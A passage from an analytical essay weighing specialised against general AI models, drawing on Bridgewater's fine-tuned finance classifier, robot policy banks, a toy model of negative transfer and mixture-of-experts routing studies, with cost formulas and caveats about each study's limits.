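The strongest result for fine-tuning comes from finance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes a model that the hedge fund Bridgewater trained to sort its investors' reading. It performs six tasks:

- decide whether a news article is relevant to a senior investor;
- decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates;
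- decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question;
- tell recurring research documents from those with new analysis, and find where the new analysis ends;
- find where the boilerplate begins in a document;
- find where it begins in an email.

General models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by experts raised this to the mid-70s, and the best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. Bridgewater fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open general model, and raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 84.7%. The fine-tuned model made 30% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 and cost about one fourteenth as much to run.

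Private judgements were decisive because they defined the right answers. Bridgewater's investors consider an article about Donald Trump's threat of tariffs on China relevant but one about his claim to Greenland irrelevant, although both are about politics and markets. An article about a small company's flotation is financial news, but it doesn't interest an investor who studies whole economies. The investors found these decisions easy but had trouble explaining them, so a prompt could convey only part of what they knew.

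Bridgewater first bought labels for its documents from non-experts, but many were wrong. It trained a model on these labels, then had the model label the same documents again. If the model's label differed from the one it had been trained on, either the case was difficult or the original label was wrong, so Bridgewater sent only those documents to the investors. It tested the final model on separate documents.

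The training method also mattered. The model did best when it was given a batch of examples from one task, then a batch from the next. When each batch mixed all the tasks, accuracy fell to 72.2%, well below GPT-5.5's. Training on several tasks together can therefore reduce accuracy or do no harm, depending on the method, which makes it hard to attribute negative transfer to breadth itself.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that Bridgewater and Thinking Machines evaluated their own work and have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used. The specialised model was also trained on labels that the general models were not. That alone could explain its lead, by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland's theorem. Testing whether being narrow also helped would require fine-tuning GPT-5.5 on the same labels.

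Correct labels can matter even when a task does not depend on private taste. Bridgewater (2026) later fine-tuned another open model, Kimi-K2.6, to turn questions into database queries, using data with verified answers. The model scored 88.55% on an expert-checked test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Bridgewater attributes the improvement to removing errors from the standard training data.

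### Counting the cost

Bridgewater's figures are a good test of the March 2026 proposal to choose the model with the most performance per unit of energy and economic cost. If running cost stands in for both, the fine-tuned model scores about 15 times as high as GPT-5.5, almost entirely because it is cheaper. The formula sets no minimum accuracy, so even Qwen before fine-tuning would score about eight times as high as GPT-5.5 if it cost the same to run as the fine-tuned version.

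A better measure would include the cost of mistakes. If labels and training cost *F*, each answer from the specialist is cheaper by *s*, its error rate is lower by *d*, and a mistake costs *k* on average, the specialist has paid for itself after

$$n=\frac{F}{s+dk}$$

answers. Suppose *F* is $200,000 and a general model charges 2 cents per document. At one fourteenth of the price, the specialist saves about 1.9 cents each time. If mistakes cost nothing, it breaks even after about 10.8 million documents. If each mistake wastes 50 cents of an analyst's time, Bridgewater's reduction in errors of 6.5 percentage points brings this down to about 3.9 million.

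At 10,000 documents a day, that is the difference between three years and 13 months. Over three years, new general models may well become cheaper or more accurate than the specialist. The labels would stay useful longer than the model, because Bridgewater could use them to fine-tune a newer one.

The same formula shows why a cheap specialised model can be a bad choice in medicine. If it saves 1.9 cents per answer but is wrong one percentage point more often, it is worth using only if the average mistake costs less than about $1.90, and a missed cancer costs far more than that.

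### When a specialised model is worth having

These cases suggest three conditions that favour a specialised model, though there are too few of them to establish a rule.

Specialised models benefit most from relevant data that general models have never seen. Bridgewater had its investors' judgements, whereas the knowledge MedQA tests is in textbooks and journals that general models have probably read. Exclusive data are not enough by themselves. UpToDate has its own reference library, but its AI product came last on both scored tests in the *Nature Medicine* study. The data must contain answers that the task requires and that a general model would otherwise get wrong.

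The task also needs to stay the same long enough to justify the work of specialising a model. Boilerplate at the end of an email will look much the same next year, but treatment guidelines change. This favours retrieval over fine-tuning, because a hospital can update the documents a model retrieves without retraining the model.

Finally, a specialised model is worth training only if it will have enough questions to answer. A hospital that sorts a million referral letters a year by its own rules could reasonably fine-tune a small model for the job. For a rare disease that it sees four times a year, the hospital has too few examples to train a specialised model and too few cases to justify the expense, so a general model with access to the latest research is the more sensible choice.

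Microsoft is working with the Mayo Clinic on a large medical model that it plans to release in 2027, according to Inc. Russia. If Microsoft trains the model on patient records that no general model has seen, comparing it with the same model trained without those records would test medical specialisation much better than another exam would.

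## Robot control and mixture-of-experts models: specialised parts inside one system

A fair test of specialisation compares a general system with a specialised one that has the same underlying design. The medical products did not allow this comparison, but a robot experiment comes closer. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated household robot with two arms and a mobile base. A policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. One policy learned all 100 tasks in the public test BEHAVIOR 2026, including cooking hot dogs and hanging pictures. The researchers also trained a set of policies with the same design, each on a subset of the tasks.

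### One policy or a bank of policies

The test has two main measures. The success rate is the percentage of runs in which the robot completes the whole task. The Q-score is the average share of a task's goal conditions that the robot meets. A robot that puts three of four toys in a box has a Q-score of 0.75 for that run, but the run counts as a failure. The two measures can differ a lot. On a food storage task, the researchers' best system had an average Q-score of 0.84 but succeeded only once in ten runs.

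Each configuration had ten runs on each task.

| Configuration | Success rate (%) | Q-score | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 100 tasks | 27.2 | 0.460 | 70 |
| Bank of policies | 40.6 | 0.604 | 80 |
| Bank with a coordinator and corrections | 45.4 | 0.641 | 88 |

The bank succeeded in 134 more runs than the single policy, which is too many to put down to luck. Its selector was just a list of which policy to use for each task, which the researchers had drawn up from earlier evaluations. A list avoids the delay that choosing caused in SATzilla, but it can't be used for a task that isn't on it.

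Liang and colleagues warn that specialisation accounts for only part of the gain. They also chose among checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training, and adjusted how the policies ran. Choosing a checkpoint for each task might help a general policy too. AlphaFold 3, for example, performed best on different tasks at different points in training. A better control would use the best checkpoint of the 100-task policy for each task.

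The bank is also much larger. It used 25 checkpoints for the first 50 tasks, and the main parts of each policy have about 2.3 billion parameters, for a total of about 58 billion. Only one copy runs at a time, so the bank needs no more computing per movement than the single policy, but it needs far more storage. The researchers ran and reported these tests themselves.

Broad training also helped produce good specialists. The next table compares policies that started from different models and were then all trained on the same 12 tasks.

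| Starting point | Success rate (%) | Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| General model for images and text | 13.3 | 0.217 |
| The same type of model, after learning to predict robot actions | 20.8 | 0.345 |
| Policy trained on all 100 tasks | 39.7 | 0.485 |

The 12 tasks were among the 100, so the last policy had already practised them and had more robot training in total. So we can't tell how much the other 88 tasks contributed. The result still shows that a good specialist can begin as a generalist, as most medical language models do.

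A general model can also control a robot without becoming a specialist. Liang and colleagues cite an evaluation on 42 tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without task-specific training, ranked above 40 public robot policies, though it had trouble with precise and fast movements. The ranking doesn't control for model size or computing power, but it gives reason to doubt that specialised robot policies always perform better.

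### A module for failed grasps

The bank's coordinator is a general model with 27 billion parameters. It monitors for failures, queries other programs for the objects' locations, and describes how the next attempt should differ. A small network called an adapter converts this description into changes in the policy's movements.

Liang and colleagues tested a simpler adapter, with about 860,000 parameters, on a real robot that makes filter coffee. The adapter used a record of the robot's failed attempt. After the robot had failed to grasp the paper filter, the policy alone placed it on the cup in 14 of 100 further attempts. With the adapter, it succeeded in 94. For removing the used filter, the figures were 8 and 82. The policy itself did not change, so the improvement came from the adapter, which is a clear example of a module.

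Dividing a whole task into steps was less successful. The researchers trained one policy with only the full instruction and another that also received the current step from a coordinating model. On 12 tasks, the first policy succeeded in 45.8% of runs and the second in 30.8%. The second policy's success rate was about the same, 30.0%, when it ran without the step instructions, so the problem was probably its training.

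The steps of a household task often depend on one another. For example, a robot can take a bottle off a shelf with a grip that prevents it from pouring. A policy that has learned the whole task can choose a suitable grip from the start. This supports Richard Ngo's objection to Drexler that many tasks do not divide neatly into services.

### How one task can harm another

Negative transfer, on Goldfeder and colleagues' account, happens when tasks compete for capacity or push the network's parameters in opposite directions.

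Suppose a single parameter, *w*, sets how tightly a robot grips. The best value is 2 for eggs and 8 for jar lids, and the loss for each task is the squared distance from its best value:

$$L_{\text{egg}}=(w-2)^2,\qquad L_{\text{lid}}=(w-8)^2.$$

Training uses the gradient, or slope, of the loss to change *w* in the direction that reduces the loss. At *w* = 0 the gradients are −4 and −16, so both tasks push *w* up, and practice with lids makes the robot better with eggs. Once *w* passes 2, the tasks push it in opposite directions. At *w* = 5 the gradients are 6 and −6, which cancel out, so training stops with a loss of 9 on each task, whereas two specialists would each reach zero.

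The rarer task ends up with the higher loss. If the robot practises with lids nine times as often as with eggs, *w* settles at 7.4, which gives a loss of 0.36 for lids and 29.16 for eggs.

Adding one parameter removes the conflict. If the grip is *w* for lids and *w* + *v* for eggs, both losses are zero when *w* = 8 and *v* = −6. The tasks conflicted only because the network had too few parameters to use a different grip for each.

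Real networks have billions of parameters, so they can make many such exceptions, though training may not find them. In the robot experiment, too, broad training gave policies a good start, and narrower training then improved them. The example shows one way this could happen, but the experiment did not measure the gradients.

Earlier studies suggest that model size matters beyond this example. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project trained policies on pooled data from many kinds of robot. For robots with little data of their own, a small policy called RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often than the methods developed for each robot. On a Google robot with plenty of data, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for the same type of policy trained only on that robot's data. RT-2-X, a much larger policy trained on pooled data, reached 91%. It was also trained on web images and text, so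 its size may not be the only reason it did better.

Alexis Conneau and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2020. As they increased the number of languages from 7 to 100, the score of a fixed-size network on a test of language understanding fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. Languages with little text benefited at first from training alongside others, and using a larger network reduced the decline. Broad training thus seems to help most when a task has little data, and to do most harm when the network is small and the task already has plenty of data.

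### The argument from finite capacity

A network has a fixed number of parameters, and if its tasks together need more, it must do worse on at least one of them than a network of the same size that does only that task. This doesn't establish how many parameters the tasks need together.

Suppose each of 100 tasks needs 100 units of capacity, and 90 of those units, which might recognise objects and judge distances, are the same for every task. A hundred separate specialists need 10,000 units in total. One general network needs the 90 shared units plus 10 for each task, or 1,090. That is about 11 times the size of one specialist, but about a ninth of the size of all 100 together. Whether the general network is expensive depends on whether the buyer wants one task done or all 100.

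The theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* shows that breadth causes no loss when capacity, data and training are all sufficient. The proof is short. Let $\Delta_t$ be the avoidable loss on task *t* that results from treating different situations as the same. For an equal mixture of *T* tasks, the avoidable loss is the average:

$$\Delta_{\text{mix}}=\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\cdots+\Delta_T}{T}.$$

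None of these terms can be negative, because merging situations can never improve the best possible prediction. Suppose the right probability of "yes" is 90% in one situation and 10% in another, and the two are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 50% in both, which gives a loss of 1 bit per answer, compared with 0.47 bits for a model that can. Merging the situations therefore adds 0.53 bits. If the right probability were 90% in both, merging them would add nothing. Since no term is negative, their average can be zero only if every term is zero, so a model with no avoidable loss on the mixture has none on any task.

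A generalist that does worse than a specialist must therefore lack capacity, data or successful training. The paper has further results on these problems. Some loss is unavoidable if no setting of a network's parameters can keep every distinction the tasks require. With too little data, a learner may keep the wrong distinctions. A network may also keep the right distinctions but use them poorly.

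The theorem guarantees much less about a model that is only nearly perfect. An average avoidable loss of 0.01 bits over 100 tasks could mean a loss of 0.01 bits on each task, or 1 bit on one task and none on the others. A good average score can therefore hide a serious weakness in one task, which matters to anyone who wants the model only for that task.

Another result in the paper helps explain how breadth could cause such a weakness. It concerns a learner that incurs a penalty for every distinction it keeps, and keeps one only if the average improvement in its predictions exceeds the penalty. Suppose a distinction improves predictions by 0.2 on one task and is useless on all others, and the penalty is 0.03. A specialist in that task will keep the distinction, but a generalist with ten equally common tasks will drop it because the average improvement is only 0.02. The paper does not claim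 that ordinary training follows this rule exactly.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that a small share of the training data can be enough for a model to learn a distinction. A tiny language model was trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses a lot of brackets, with varying amounts of the code stripped of its brackets. The test measured how much more predictable correct code was to the model than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was about zero when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. A tenth of the exposure therefore produced nearly 60% of the effect, though this is only one skill in one very small model.

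### How mixture-of-experts models work

A mixture-of-experts model has a large capacity but uses only part of it at a time. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them.

The router represents each expert *i* by a list of learned numbers, $\mathbf r_i$, and the current token by another list, $\mathbf x$. It gives the expert a score of $s_i=\mathbf r_i\cdot\mathbf x$ and keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores. If *K* is the set of chosen experts, a common way to combine their outputs is

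$$\mathbf y=\sum_{i\in K}g_i\,E_i(\mathbf x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in K}e^{s_j}},$$

where $E_i(\mathbf x)$ is the output of expert *i*. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* = 2, the layer runs only the first two. It adds 73% of the first expert's output to 27% of the second's.

The router makes a new choice for every token in every layer, so a question about kidneys passes through many experts rather than going to a single kidney expert. DeepSeek-R1, for example, routes each token to 8 of 256 experts in each of these layers, which allows about 400 trillion combinations per layer.

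Without some correction, a few experts tend to take over. An expert that gets more tokens early on also gets more training, improves faster and attracts still more tokens. Designers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty. The Switch Transformer, a Google model from 2021 that chose one expert per token, used a penalty proportional to

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i,$$

where *N* is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, and $P_i$ the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, this is 1 if the work is evenly spread and 4 if one expert gets everything. An even spread also keeps all the processors busy when the experts run on different ones.

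Load balancing can work against specialisation by subject. If a batch of training text is entirely medical, a penalty calculated on that batch encourages the router to spread medical text over all the experts. Calculating the penalty over a larger and more varied batch makes it easier for some experts to handle mostly medicine.

Mistral Large 4, a current model, has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, under 5%, for each token. Using all of them would take about 21 times as much calculation. The unused parameters still take up memory, because the next token may need them.

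This saving does not depend on experts specialising by subject. In *Hash Layers for Large Sparse Models* (2021), Stephen Roller and colleagues replaced the learned router with a fixed, random assignment of each word or word fragment to an expert. Their models did about as well as ones with learned routers, and sometimes better. Each expert specialised in its own set of words, but none covered a subject such as law or medicine.

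### What the experts specialise in

When Mistral's researchers examined an earlier model, Mixtral, in 2024, they found no obvious division of its experts by topic. The model used them in similar proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy papers, and papers from physics, mathematics and related fields. Grammar and format seemed to matter more. For instance, the spaces that indent lines of code often went to the same experts. However, Mixtral had only eight experts per layer, and models with hundreds can divide the work more finely.

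In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the SimpleFold developers, compared newer models on text from seven fields. They recorded how often each model used each expert and scored how much the pattern for each field differed from the others. A score of 0 means that the model uses the same experts in the same proportions for every field, and 1 means that a field shares no experts with the others.

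| Model | Medicine | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The Qwen models separate subjects more than GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 do, but all four are far from both complete separation and none. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger size leads to more specialised routing, but their figures don't support this. On their measure of how strongly a subject favours particular experts, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 1.09 for medicine, and the one with 235 billion scored 0.99.

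These scores also do not show that an expert contains medical knowledge. Medical and legal texts use different words, so even a router that used only the current word would send them to partly different experts. To separate subject from vocabulary, one could compare texts that use the same words with different meanings, such as "discharge" in a hospital letter, a bankruptcy order and a battery manual.

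### Removing experts

Removing an expert is a better test of what it does than observing when it is active, just as brain damage is better evidence of a region's function than a scan. If removing one expert impaired medical answers but not legal ones, and removing another did the reverse, this double dissociation would show that the two experts specialise by subject.

In 2025 Zunhai Su and colleagues described a few "super experts" in several models. Removing just three of the 6,144 experts across all layers of a version of Qwen3 made its output repetitive and uninformative. These experts are specialised in that others can't replace them, but the whole system depends on them, much as face and object recognition both depend on the early layers of a vision network.

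In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers introduced an architecture with one or more shared experts, which process every token so that the other experts don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. When the researchers switched off the shared expert in a small model and had the router choose one extra expert from the rest, the prediction loss rose from 1.81 to 2.41. The model used the same amount of computing, so the increase came from losing what the shared expert had learned.

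Zican Dong and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could remove half of DeepSeek-R1's experts with about the same performance in a chosen field. They used a few examples from the field to decide which experts to keep. This suggests that many experts aren't needed for a given field, even in a model with fairly mixed routing. But removing half the experts at once can't show what any one of them does.

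Removing an expert can therefore harm almost every skill or barely affect a particular one. These studies do not show as clear a division as the one Dobs and colleagues found between faces and objects.

Wang and colleagues also report large gains in specialised fields from further training that focused on the experts each field used most, with 15% of the original training resources. This would make routing patterns useful to engineers, but it would not show that those experts serve only one field, since training can improve an expert at one skill while it continues to serve several.

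### Do general models win by specialising internally?

Goldfeder and colleagues write that models that route their inputs "achieve their best performance through internal specialization". This is right in a weak sense, because the experts in a layer have different parameters and do different things. A layer of identical experts would waste nearly all its capacity.

Their argument depends on the stronger claim that a network performs competing tasks better when it keeps them separate. Mixture-of-experts models are poor evidence for this. Designers can use them just to add capacity without a matching increase in computing, and assigning words to experts at random provides much of that benefit. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong general model even though it uses many of the same experts for different subjects. Wang and colleagues call specialisation necessary for good performance, but their routing measures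 don't include accuracy, so they can't establish this.

The robot policies are better evidence for the stronger claim, because the bank separated groups of tasks and performed much better, though the extra parameters and the choice of checkpoints could explain part of the gain. The face and object network shows that ordinary training can produce separation when it is useful, so engineers may not need to impose it.

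Liang and colleagues suggest a design that could distinguish between these explanations. All tasks would share the parts that interpret images and instructions, and a learned router would choose among small networks that control movement. With a shared part of 2 billion parameters and 25 movement networks of 300 million each, the system would have about 9.5 billion parameters, against about 58 billion for 25 complete policies. The natural comparison is with a single policy of the same size, without a router, trained with the same amount of compute. Liang and colleagues have not yet made this comparison.
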